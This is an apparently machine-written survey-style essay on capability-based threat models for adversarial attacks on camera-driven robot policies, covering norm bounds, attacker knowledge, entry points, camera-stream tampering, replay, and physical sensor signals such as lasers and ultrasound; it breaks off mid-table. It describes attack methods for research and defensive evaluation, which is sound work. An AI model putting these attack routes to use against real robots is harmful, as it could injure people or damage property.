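# Capability-based threat models for adversarial attacks on robot policies

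## Robot policies that act on camera images, and how they are attacked

A robot policy is a function, nowadays usually a trained neural network, that turns sensor readings into the robot's next movements. Many policies depend chiefly on camera images, so anyone who can alter those images, or the scene in front of the camera, may be able to make the robot fail. A threat model describes what such an attacker wants, knows and can do. A capability-based threat model for a robot specifies where the attacker can intervene, what they can find out, how much they can interfere, what they cannot reach, and which outcomes count as harm. Without those details, a reader who learns that an attack halved a robot's success rate cannot tell who could carry it out.

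### One task from start to finish

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of attacks and defences, treat a policy as a conditional probability. Leaving out the time indices, it is

π(a | v, s, l)

or the probability of each possible action *a*, given the camera images *v*, the robot's own state *s* (its joint positions, for instance, or the pose of its hand) and a written instruction *l*. Some policies do without *s*. Most learn by imitation: people steer a robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the actions those people took.

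One instruction in a widely used set of simulated tasks is "pick up the alphabet soup and put it in the basket". The policy receives this instruction, an image of the table and the state of the arm, and outputs a short sequence of actions called an action chunk. Each action here is seven numbers, of which three move the hand, three turn it and one opens or closes the gripper. The robot carries out part of the chunk and then queries the policy again with a new observation. This query is called a replanning step. In *VLA-Corrector* (2026), for example, the robot replans after every five actions, so an episode (one attempt at the task) of 150 actions would contain 30 replanning steps.

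Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop, because each action changes the scene and therefore the next observation. Suppose the gripper closes and misses the can. The next image may show the can still standing on the table, and a good policy will try again. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, use a similar missed grasp to point out that a closed gripper does not prove the hold is secure. The episode succeeds if the can ends up in the basket before time runs out. The task success rate is the share of episodes that succeed.

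### Policies that follow instructions and policies that also predict

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. It typically has an image encoder, a language model that combines the image with the instruction, and a decoder that produces the actions. OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes, outputs actions as tokens, much as a language model outputs pieces of words. The π0 model instead starts from random numbers and turns them step by step into a sequence of continuous movements.

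OpenVLA's weights are public, and Li and colleagues report that most published attack and defence studies use it as their main target. This makes the studies easier to compare, but OpenVLA is no longer a strong policy. In the undisturbed trials of *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a test of 17 policies, it completed 64.6% of episodes, while several newer policies exceeded 97%. An attack that works on OpenVLA may or may not work on the newer ones.

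A world-action model (WAM) learns to predict the near future as well as the actions to take. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, describe four ways of using the prediction:

- The model generates images of the future, and a separate module works out which actions would lead there. Errors in the predicted images can then carry over into the actions.
- The model stops short of finished images and passes the video network's internal features to the action module, which saves computing time.
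- One network generates the future and the actions together.
- The model predicts the future only during training, as an extra lesson, and the robot runs without it.

According to *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026), LingBot-VA predicts images and actions together while the robot runs, whereas Fast-WAM predicts video only during training and outputs only actions in use. If a model predicts images at run time, a safety monitor can inspect them before the robot moves, but an attacker can also try to corrupt them.

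### LIBERO, the usual test bed

Most experiments in this field use *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated robot-arm tasks built to study how robots keep learning new skills. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations. One group of ten tasks varies only where objects stand, another varies which objects are present, and a third varies the goal. The other 100 tasks mix these variations, and ten of those 100 are long tasks with several stages. The simulator checks success using formal conditions, such as whether one object is in another.

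Policy developers normally use 40 of the tasks, the three groups of ten plus the ten long ones. Each task has 50 starting positions, which makes 2,000 episodes. Scores on this test are now close to 100%. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0% for its own model, and the best method listed in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reaches 99.6%. These high scores are useful for studying attacks because if a policy almost never fails on its own, nearly every failure during an attack is due to the interference.

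A high score is weak evidence that a policy is robust, though. The MachEmbodied-U0 model fell to 82.5% on LIBERO-Plus, which varies lighting, camera position, wording and other conditions. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, changes introduced during the episode cut success by 26.5 percentage points on average, with no attacker involved. The same work found that policies still made the grasping motion when the experimenters removed the target object, and still went to its familiar place when they moved it. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless tokens, the arm moved almost exactly as before. The researchers do not go as far as calling this memorisation. Whatever the cause, it complicates attack tests, because a policy that makes little use of the image could survive a tampered image for that reason alone, and an evaluator might mistake that for robustness.

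### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs "specifically designed to force a machine learning system to produce erroneous outputs". This definition depends on the attacker's intent, so lens glare or random sensor noise that makes a robot drop a can is not an adversarial example. It does not limit the size of the change, so both a large printed pattern on the table and a change too faint for a person to notice can qualify.

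Many studies add a size limit of their own, and the most common measure is the maximum norm. Write δ for the difference between the altered image and the original. The maximum norm of δ is the largest change, up or down, to any single number in the image, and the attacker must keep it at or below a limit called epsilon:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A colour pixel usually consists of three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. If the original pixel is (120, 64, 200) and ε is 8, the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208. The attacker may therefore change the pixel to (128, 56, 208) but not to (129, 64, 200), which moves red by 9, even though the total change is much smaller. The attacker may change every pixel at once within the same limit, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such numbers.

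Values of ε can be compared only when they use the same pixel scale. Software often rescales pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so a limit of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.03. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026), a study of attacks on WAMs, uses images scaled from −1 to 1 and sets ε to 0.06. Because that range is twice as wide, this limit is also roughly 8/255 on the 0–1 scale. Comparing 0.06 with 0.03 directly would make one attacker seem twice as strong as the other.

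The maximum norm gives researchers an exact, repeatable limit, but Carlini and colleagues themselves call norm-bounded threat models a highly limited match for real-world threats.

### How attacking a robot differs from attacking an image classifier

An image classifier returns one label for each picture, and an evaluator checks each label separately against the right answer. A robot policy has no single right answer for each image, since many slightly different movements will pick up the same can, so failure is judged over the whole episode. This also means the attacker has to aim for failure less directly. In *BadWAM*, the attacker cannot know during the episode whether the task will fail, so the attack pushes the policy's actions as far as it can from what they would otherwise have been. A large shift in the actions is only a proxy for failure, because some large shifts are harmless.

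Small errors can add up. If an altered image shifts the hand by one millimetre per action, always in the same direction, and the policy replans every five actions, the hand is 5 mm off after one replanning step. After twenty steps without correction it is 10 cm off, more than the width of a soup can. In an episode that Li and colleagues show in *BadWAM*, the arm at first approaches the right area, then drifts, knocks over nearby objects and fails to grasp the second item. Across their trials, failed episodes had accumulated much larger action shifts than successful ones. Imitation learning has long had a similar problem even without an attacker, because once the hand strays somewhere the demonstrators never went, the policy has few examples to go by.

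The loop can also correct errors, because each new image shows where the hand really is and the policy can steer back. In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) altered the camera image to corrupt the future that LingBot-VA predicts. Even with a large perturbation, task success fell only from 97.8% to 96.6%, which they attribute to feedback from the environment. Feedback is probably only part of the explanation, because the attack targeted the prediction and not the actions, and Chen and colleagues describe the prediction's influence on the actions as weak at the level of whole tasks. Feedback offers little protection if the attacker can alter the images that carry it. When they directly attacked the actions of a different policy, RynnVLA-002, its success rate was 0%.

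The timing of an attack also matters because the policy can correct course only when it replans, and between replanning steps the robot moves without using new camera images. An attack may also end before the episode does. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) points out that most evaluations leave the interference in place throughout, so they cannot show whether the robot would have recovered afterwards. The duration of an attack may affect recovery, since an earlier experiment with faults in a robot's joints found that the longer a fault lasted, the less often the robot recovered after it ended.

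Finally, an attack on a robot policy can break objects or injure people, which is harder to put right than a wrong label. *BadWAM* reports results only from simulation because its attack searches for movements that make the task fail, and the experimenters could not predict how much harm those movements might do on a real robot.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

Security researchers usually divide a threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and Carlini and colleagues use this division for attacks on machine learning. The goal may be to cause any failure (an untargeted attack) or one chosen behaviour, such as putting the can in the bin instead of the basket (a targeted attack). The attacker's knowledge ranges from complete access to the model's internals (white-box) to no access (black-box). Capability covers what the attacker can change and by how much.

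Their main argument for specifying a threat model is that it makes a claim testable. "This robot resists attacks" is trivially false if the attacker may rewrite the policy's parameters, and nobody can refute it if its author may exclude each successful attack afterward. An experiment can refute a more specific claim, such as "This robot completes 90% of its tasks when an attacker who knows the policy changes each pixel value in its camera images by at most 8."

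*BadWAM* illustrates the three parts for a robot. The attacker's goal is any task failure. The attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but can submit images and see its outputs. The attacker can also intercept the camera image and replace it with an altered version, within the limit ε, before it reaches the policy, but cannot change the instruction, the robot's state or the model itself. Li and colleagues do not claim that the same alterations would work as physical patterns.

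*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the same three headings and adds the stage at which the attack happens. For predictive systems, it divides attackers' goals into loss of availability, loss of integrity (the system misperforms) and loss of privacy. It also lists six capabilities, including control of the training data, control of the inputs to a trained model and the ability to submit queries. Under this taxonomy, altering a robot's camera image so that the robot fails its task is an evasion attack, because it happens after training, violates integrity and requires control of the inputs.

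That classification is correct but coarse for a robot. "Control of the inputs" covers both a visitor who leaves a printed pattern on the table and an intruder who rewrites the image data inside the robot's computer. The visitor needs no access to software but has to cope with lighting and camera angle, whereas the intruder can set each pixel value exactly after breaking in. To decide which of them to worry about, an evaluator has to describe the robot's control loop in more detail than the general taxonomy does.

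This discussion covers attacks made while the robot is running. It excludes poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or the model beforehand, for instance by adding altered demonstrations to a shared dataset. It also excludes backdoor attacks, which usually combine the two stages, with the attacker planting a hidden response during training and later showing the camera a trigger. Both call for a different investigation, into who supplied the data and the model. A policy with flawless training data can still fail when someone alters the images it receives from its camera.

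## What a norm bound says about an attacker and what it leaves out

In many studies of adversarial examples, the only explicit limit on the attacker is a norm bound, which caps the size of the change to the input at ε. We can infer very little from this cap about who the attacker is or what they could do to a working robot.

### The norm-only problem

Most methods for attacking robot policies come from research on image classifiers. Let x be an image, y its correct label and L the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, write the attacker's problem in roughly this form:

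maximise L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker searches all changes to the input no larger than ε for the one that most increases the loss L, which measures the error in the classifier's answer. The size of a change may be measured by the maximum norm or another norm, such as the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The evaluator repeats the search for many test images and reports how often the classifier is wrong. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers on defences, many of which did not state them clearly. For a robot, L can measure the shift in the policy's actions.

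Suppose an evaluator reports that image changes within ε = 8, on the 0–255 scale, cut a robot's success at putting the soup in the basket from 97% to 40%. A reader cannot tell from this who could have made the changes, because both a remote intruder and a technician with access to the camera cable could stay within that limit. The reader also cannot tell when the changes were made. In an episode with 30 replanning steps, an attacker could alter all 30 images or only the one just before the grasp and stay within ε = 8 either way. The bound also doesn't specify what the attacker knows about the policy, or whether they want the robot to drop the can or throw it at somebody.

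The standard problem also assumes that the attacker starts from an image drawn at random from the test data. Real attackers often choose their own starting point. In a closed loop, a successful early attack also changes the images available to the attacker later.

### What the attacker is free to do

Gilmer and colleagues recommend starting from the attacker's action space, meaning the inputs the attacker is free to produce. They distinguish five cases:

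- For an indistinguishable perturbation, the attacker has to start from an input they did not choose, and a person must not be able to detect any change.
- For a content-preserving perturbation, the attacker again starts from a given input but may change it visibly as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, since the viewers still get to see the fight.
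- A non-suspicious input can be anything that looks real to a person. A banned visitor can wear any disguise that gets past both the face-recognition camera and the guards.
- A content-constrained input can be anything that carries a particular payload. Spam has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run.
- An unconstrained input can be anything at all. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can hold whatever they like in front of it.

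Small norm bounds best fit cases where the changed input must be indistinguishable from the original, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product or service where an attacker would need this. A subtle change may help an attacker go unnoticed for longer, but an attacker who cannot make one can usually make a more visible change instead.

The same reasoning applies to robots. If a robot arm works alone at night, nobody is there to notice a strange poster in front of its camera. In a staffed kitchen, the attacker would need something less odd, perhaps a patterned tea towel. The image with the towel still wouldn't have to resemble the image without it, because nobody compares the two. Even an intruder who alters images inside the robot's computer may have no human viewer to fool. In that case, a small ε needs some other justification, such as an automatic detector that would flag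 larger changes.

### Equal norms and unequal effects

The norm is a poor measure even of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an entire image sideways by one pixel. Few people would see the difference, yet the change is large under any of the usual norms. Where a black object meets a white table, the shift can change a pixel's value by 255, about 32 times the limit of 8.

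The opposite problem arises when changes of the same size have different meanings. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with a maximum norm of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation left a picture of a rose hip, but the fourth alteration produced a picture of something else. No value of ε can admit the three harmless changes and exclude the fourth, and a classifier that answered "rose hip" all four times would be wrong about the last. The same problem arises for robot policies at large values of ε. If somebody really moves the can, many pixel values change a great deal, and a policy that acted as before would reach for the wrong place.

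*Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) compares several kinds of noise on robot images, all within the same small bound of ε = 8/255. The goal was to protect data by publishing robot demonstrations that people can use to test existing policies but not to train new ones. The researchers altered images from one group of LIBERO tasks and gave them to SmolVLA, a VLA already trained on clean images. Random sign noise, which pushes each value up or down at random, raised the error in the policy's predicted actions by 66%. Colour offsets applied patch by patch raised it by 27%, and a pattern that encoded the demonstrated actions raised it by only 3.8%.

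Training new policies on the altered images reversed the order. A policy trained on images with random sign noise completed 73.8% of 500 episodes in the undisturbed simulator, almost the same as the 74.2% for a policy trained on clean images. A policy trained on images with the pattern that encoded the actions completed none. Random sign noise had disturbed an existing policy most, but at the same ε it was nearly harmless as training data. The existing policy's action errors were measured on recorded images, so they do not show how many tasks it would have failed in closed loop.

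The effect of a change also depends on where it falls in the image and how the attacker chooses it. A maximum-norm bound applies the same limit to every part of the image, but in one analysed frame, a quarter of the image accounted for 93% of the policy's estimated response to small changes. In Chen and colleagues' attack on predicted futures, optimised changes did far more damage than random noise of the same size.

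Robustness within a norm bound may also fail to carry over to changes outside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested the then-leading defence for a classifier of handwritten digits, which was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 on a 0–1 scale. They altered only the background, by any amount, so that a person could still read the digit. The classifier had no robustness to these changes. A cruder attack, drawing a line across the image at a random angle without any knowledge of the model, typically caused an error within about six queries.

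### Easier ways to cause the same failure

Many papers on defences open with the example of a stop sign that an attacker has subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could simply knock the sign over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs already get knocked over by accident, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, and making its sign classifier resistant to faint changes would not help with that.

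Later tests on real cars support the point about effort. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sticker attacks on four commercial car models. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor copies of the stickers probably don't explain the difference, because the stickers did work on the research models they were designed for. One probable reason is that many commercial systems remember a detected sign until the car passes it, so an attack that hides the sign has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. An attack could still be completely reliable against one car's sign recognition, though.

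For robot arms, ordinary disturbances can serve the same role as the fallen sign. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moved the external camera in the simulator or changed the arm's starting pose, and measured how often the policies still completed their tasks. It drew these changes from a fixed set of variations and did not search for the worst one.

| Policy | Undisturbed | Camera moved | Arm's starting pose changed |
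|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% |

Moving a camera changes pixel values along almost every edge in the image, so a norm-only test with a small ε would exclude it, even though a person can do it by bumping the camera mount. Newer policies handle such changes much better than older ones. The model in *E0.5* (2026) completed 84.37% of tasks with a moved camera and 83.74% with a changed starting pose, so about one attempt in six still failed.

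An attacker can also add an object to the scene. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), a single 3 cm sphere with an adversarial texture lowered the success rates of several VLAs by 31.2% to 39.9% on average. A small object like this may change a few pixels by a large amount and leave the rest unchanged, so a maximum-norm limit describes this kind of attack badly.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to change anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for the system to make a mistake. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its undisturbed episodes in tests by Fei and colleagues, which would give such an attacker plenty of opportunities. A defence that makes a policy more robust to small pixel changes but less reliable in ordinary use could therefore leave its owner worse off.

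Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with the others on how to weigh this loss of ordinary accuracy. He held that the number of errors a model makes is often less important for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers are present. Using published results for one defended image classifier, the paper calculates that the defence would be worth the loss only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. An evaluator cannot make that calculation from ε alone.

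### What norm bounds are good for

These criticisms apply to treating a norm bound as a full description of an attacker. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the measure intended it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. That mostly hasn't happened so far, but there are good reasons to keep the toy problem.

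A bound keeps the test from becoming trivial. An attacker who may replace the whole image can hide the can completely, and no policy that depends on the camera could be expected to find it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about attackers in general, and adds that a shared limit lets researchers compare methods under the same conditions. The maximum norm is particularly convenient because a computer can check it immediately for any image and any task, and can easily bring an oversized change back within the limit.

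Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that attackers on language models are usually allowed to submit any text they like, and that without a limit on the input, researchers have no common way to compare attacks and defences. They describe robustness within a norm bound as necessary but not sufficient, and note that the norm-bounded problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, which suggests that it is still worth studying.

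Norm bounds also let researchers study the worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A deliberate search within a precisely defined set of changes has a much better chance of finding it. This kind of testing is useful even if nobody wants to attack the system, and Goodfellow likewise defends research on small perturbations as basic science about neural networks.

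Under the looser action spaces, two laboratories could apply the same rule differently, because no known function can decide whether a change preserves an image's content or whether an object looks suspicious. As a practical substitute, Gilmer and colleagues suggest listing families of acceptable changes and keeping some of them out of training to test whether a defence copes with unfamiliar ones. An evaluator who describes the attacker's capabilities needs limits like these that other people can check.

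### A formal definition

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, treats a claim about an attack as meaningful only under an explicit threat model, which covers the attacker's access, permissions, budget and timing, among other things. A capability-based threat model brings these conditions together.

Fix a policy and a set of tasks. An attack strategy g is a complete plan for the attacker, covering any preparation beforehand and a rule for what to do at each moment of the episode, given everything the attacker has seen so far. The plan may involve chance, and it may consist of doing nothing. Let J(g) be the probability that the robot completes its task when the attacker follows g. If G is the set of all strategies that the threat model permits, then

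V(G) = inf { J(g) : g in G }

V(G) is the lowest expected task success that any permitted strategy can force. The definition uses an infimum (inf) because strategies may get arbitrarily close to this value without reaching it.

Each entry in the threat model helps determine G. The entry point and the exclusions determine which parts of the robot's loop a strategy may act on, and the budget removes strategies that change too much, last too long or use too many queries. The attacker's knowledge limits how it can prepare a strategy. A black-box attacker's strategies exclude a pixel pattern computed from the policy's weights, even though the attacker could in principle find that pattern by luck. The attacker's goal determines what J measures. For a targeted attack, J would be the probability that the robot avoids the behaviour the attacker wants.

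The definition generalises one from reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) let an attacker replace each state s that the policy observes with another from a permitted set B(s). They define the policy's worst-case value as the lowest expected reward that such an attacker can force. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the letter G for the set of attackers in this framework. In their framework, Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker changes only what the policy observes, not the real state. B(s) can therefore represent false pixel values but not a person who moves the can, whereas G can include both.

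Their analysis also helps explain why pixel changes with equal norms can have unequal effects. They prove that the strongest attacker can reduce the reward by at most a constant times the largest change that any permitted observation causes in the policy's choice of actions. The size of the pixel change does not appear in this bound, so a large change that hardly affects the actions does little harm. But if each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before, the constant is nearly 20,000 times the largest reward for a single step, which makes the bound too loose to guarantee much about a long task.

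### More freedom for the attacker never raises V

Suppose one threat model permits the strategies in G₁ and another permits all of those and perhaps more, so that G₁ is a subset of G₂. Then

V(G₂) ≤ V(G₁)

Every strategy g in G₁ is also in G₂, so V(G₂) ≤ J(g) for every g in G₁. V(G₁) is by definition the greatest lower bound on these J(g) values, so V(G₂) ≤ V(G₁).

In an invented example, an attacker can either do nothing, in which case the robot succeeds 97% of the time, or dim the lights, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time. V is then 90%. If the attacker can also put up a poster that cuts success to 60%, V falls to 60%. Adding the option to smear the lens, which cuts success to 75%, would leave V at 60% because the poster is more damaging.

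This result means that raising ε from 4 to 8 cannot raise V if everything else stays the same, because every change within 4 is also within 8. Letting the attacker alter every image instead of only one cannot raise V either. A white-box attacker can ignore what they know and act as a black-box attacker would, so V is never higher for white-box access than for black-box access. Robustness to white-box attackers therefore implies robustness to black-box attackers, as Carlini and colleagues note, but the reverse does not hold.

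Measured success rates do not always follow this order, though, because evaluators never measure V directly. They run an attack algorithm, which finds some permitted strategy ĝ, and count how often the robot succeeds against it. Since ĝ is only one member of G,

J(ĝ) ≥ V(G)

A measured success rate is therefore an upper bound on V, apart from sampling error, and a better search might lower the measured rate. If the measured rate rises when the attacker gains more freedom, which Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion, the search was probably incomplete. Sampling error can be several percentage points. If a robot completes 80 of 200 episodes under attack, the measured rate is 40%, but the true rate against that attack could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 47%.

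The gap between J(ĝ) and V(G) can be very large. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) re-examined five defences for image classifiers, using a stronger search within the same norm bounds. One defence fell from 75% accuracy to 0%, and another from 75% to below 10%. A third, which relied on training with adversarial examples, stayed at roughly its earlier 47%. Because the bounds had not changed, the drops came from attacks that were already permitted but that the earlier evaluations had not found.

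A mathematical certificate approaches V from the other side, by proving that no permitted strategy can push success below some value. Together, a certificate and an attack bracket the true figure:

certified lower bound ≤ V(G) ≤ J(ĝ)

V is usually too hard to compute exactly. Schwinn and colleagues point out that even the simpler problem for a single input is NP-hard in most practical cases, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. They also report that certificates often scale poorly and fall far below the results of attacks. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) adds random noise to smooth a policy's behaviour, then derives a guaranteed minimum for its cumulative reward over every sequence of observation changes within a norm bound. Such a proof needs a mathematically exact set of attacks, which a norm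 bound provides, unlike a phrase such as "any object that looks normal".

### A norm bound as one entry among several

A capability-based model can include a norm bound as one of its conditions. For example, an intruder might be able to replace the camera image before it reaches the policy and submit 1,000 queries per episode, without knowing the policy's weights or being able to touch the instruction or the arm. The intruder must also keep every pixel change within ε = 8. Together, these conditions define a set G. Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both include their norm bounds in lists of this kind.

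If the evaluator keeps only ε = 8, a reader can't tell which set of strategies the evaluator meant. The attacker might be able to change every image or only one, with or without knowing the weights, and V could differ in each case. Including the other entries leaves the norm bound just as precise.

Carlini and colleagues defend norm bounds by arguing that a system which fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. This follows if the realistic attacker's set of possible actions includes everything the norm-bounded attacker can do. An intruder who can write any pixel values, with the same knowledge and timing, can also make the small changes that a norm bound allows. But a visitor who can only leave objects on the table cannot set each pixel value separately, so a system's failure against those small changes does not prove that the visitor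 could make it fail.

A robot that withstands an attacker who makes small pixel changes may still fail against the visitor, who can cover a third of the camera image with a tea towel. Each attacker can do things the other cannot, so the norm bound cannot rank them. An evaluator worried about both needs to work out which parts of the robot's control loop each can reach, then test both.

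## Stating where the attacker can intervene

A capability-based threat model starts with the entry point, which is the first part of the robot's loop that the attacker can directly change. The other entries depend on it. For instance, a limit on pixel values is irrelevant if the attacker can only push boxes around on a table.

### An attack space from control engineering

Control engineers met this problem before robots had learned policies. In a water plant, sensors send measurements over a network to a controller, which sends commands back to the pumps. An attacker might interfere with the measurements, the commands or the water itself. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, describe such an attacker by three quantities:

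- Model knowledge is what the attacker knows in advance about the physical process, the controller and the alarm that watches for faults.
- Disclosure resources are the measurements and commands that the attacker can read during the attack.
- Disruption resources are the measurements, commands and physical equipment that the attacker can change or block.

These quantities form the axes of an "attack space", in which each kind of attack is a point. What the attacker does at time step k follows the rule

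a_k = g(K, I_k)

where K is the attacker's prior knowledge, I_k is everything the attacker has read up to that step, and a_k is the interference. The function g is the attacker's strategy, as in the definition of V(G).

The disruption resources determine where a_k enters the system. For false sensor data, the equation is

ỹ_k = y_k + Γb_k

Here y_k stands for the true measurements, ỹ_k for the ones the controller receives, and b_k for the false signal. Γ is a matrix of zeros and ones that marks which channels the attacker can alter, so an evaluator who names an entry point is in effect specifying Γ. Suppose a robot has an overhead camera, a wrist camera and joint sensors, and each counts as one channel. If the attacker can reach only the overhead camera, Γ is the column (1, 0, 0), and the wrist images and joint readings arrive unchanged whatever false signal the attacker chooses.

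Some standard attacks on control systems need very different resources:

| Attack | Prior knowledge | Reads | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | None | Sensor or command data | Nothing |
| Denial of service | None | Nothing | Blocks sensor or command data |
| Replay | None | The channels to be replayed | The same channels |
| Bias injection | Some | Nothing | Adds a constant error to sensor or command data |
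| Covert attack | Complete | All channels | All channels |

In a replay attack, the attacker records normal sensor data and later plays it back to the controller while something else happens in the plant. Teixeira and colleagues cite an experiment in which the attacker pumped water out of an irrigation system while false level readings hid the loss. Someone who can record and replace a robot's camera images could similarly show the policy old footage of a can that has since moved. This attacker doesn't need to know anything about the neural network, and the old images could differ from the true ones by far more than ε = 8.

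In a covert attack, the attacker changes the commands and adjusts the measurements so that they don't trigger the alarm. This requires complete knowledge of the system and access to every channel. A replay attack needs none of that knowledge, but it may be detected if the attacker controls only some channels. For example, the robot's joint sensors would show the arm moving while the replayed images showed it standing still.

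The equations for an attack's damage assume a linear system, but a robot with a neural-network policy is nonlinear. The axes still apply, and keeping them separate prevents the common mistake of thinking that an attacker who has read everything about a system, but can change nothing in it, has disrupted it.

### The first boundary an attack crosses

A single attack on a robot can affect many of its parts. A sticker on the table alters the image, which alters the actions, which may drive the arm into a shelf. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of 58 attacks and 61 defences, classify each attack by the first trust boundary it crosses. A trust boundary is a point where information passes into a part of the system with more authority over what the robot does. They describe an attack by four items:

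A = ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩

B₀ is the first boundary, M is the method, P is the path through the rest of the system, and E is the final effect. For the sticker, B₀ is perception, M is an adversarial patch, P runs through the policy to the actions, and E is the collision. Classifying by E would group the sticker with an intruder who drives the motors directly, although the two attacks require quite different access and different defences.

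The rule also separates a sticker from a written sign. If a sign in the scene reads "put everything in the bin" and the robot obeys, the camera and the text recognition have worked correctly. The mistake is treating the sign as an order, which a better image encoder would not fix.

The survey divides the robot and its surroundings into twelve surfaces where an attack can begin. Perception and sensors appear in 29 of the 58 attacks, and the interface through which a model issues its actions also appears in 29. Task planning appears in 17. Middleware, the software and network links that carry messages between the robot's parts, appears in only 6 attacks and 2 of the 61 defences.

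One attack can count towards several surfaces, including those it reaches only later, so the 29 attacks counted for action interfaces may not all have entered there. Liu, Guo and colleagues also warn that the counts measure research attention, not the frequency of real attacks. Machine-learning researchers can alter an image far more easily than they can break into a factory network, which may explain part of the imbalance in the counts.

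For a robot that relies on cameras, the category of perception and sensors is still too broad. It covers pixels altered inside the computer, stickers, textured objects and lasers aimed at the lens. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots built on large pretrained models, divides attacks somewhat more finely, into visual manipulation, physical signals injected into sensors, and compromised middleware. An evaluator can get the necessary detail by tracing the image back from the policy, through the data link, to the camera and the objects in front of it.

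### The digital camera stream

The attacker closest to the policy replaces image data after the camera has produced it. *BadWAM* (Li et al.) assumes this attacker in its simulated trials and explicitly excludes attacks that modify the robot's physical surroundings, so the attacker may delete a can from the image but must leave the real one on the table.

An attacker who alters the policy's input images may need access for as long as the attack lasts. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026), the attacker inserts a pattern into every image that reaches the policy and steers the robot by switching between patterns with a keyboard. The policy resumes its normal behaviour when the attacker switches the pattern off, so an attacker who loses access can no longer steer the robot this way.

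A threat model should also state how the attacker gets into the camera stream, because the route determines which cameras are exposed. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) analyses a robot that exchanges data with a nearby server and a language model in the cloud. A fixed wall camera sends video to the server over a network, where an attacker could alter the frames or substitute a false source. An attacker with sustained physical access to the robot could instead insert a device between one of its camera sensors and the onboard computer, as other researchers have demonstrated. This attack needs no software privileges, and software checks on the robot would not detect the device because the images are already false when they reach the computer. The network attacker may reach only the wall camera, and the inserted device affects only the camera it is connected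 to.

### The physical sensor

An attacker can also corrupt the image before it becomes data. *Phantom Menace*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, studied eight ways of sending physical signals into a robot's sensors, six for cameras and two for microphones. The signals include laser light, projected images, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound. Ultrasound can blur a picture by disrupting a camera's image stabilisation.

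Their attacker can only send such signals. The attacker cannot change the image digitally and knows neither the policy's internals nor which sensors the robot uses. Not knowing the sensors is hard to reconcile with the ultrasound attack, which needs a camera with image stabilisation. An attacker who did not know the hardware would have to guess or try several methods.

The researchers first simulated the attacks on LIBERO and then carried them out on a real Franka Panda arm, with ten trials per condition. Their results for the π0 policy were:

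| Attack on cameras | Simulated success, strongest setting | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 10 of 10 |
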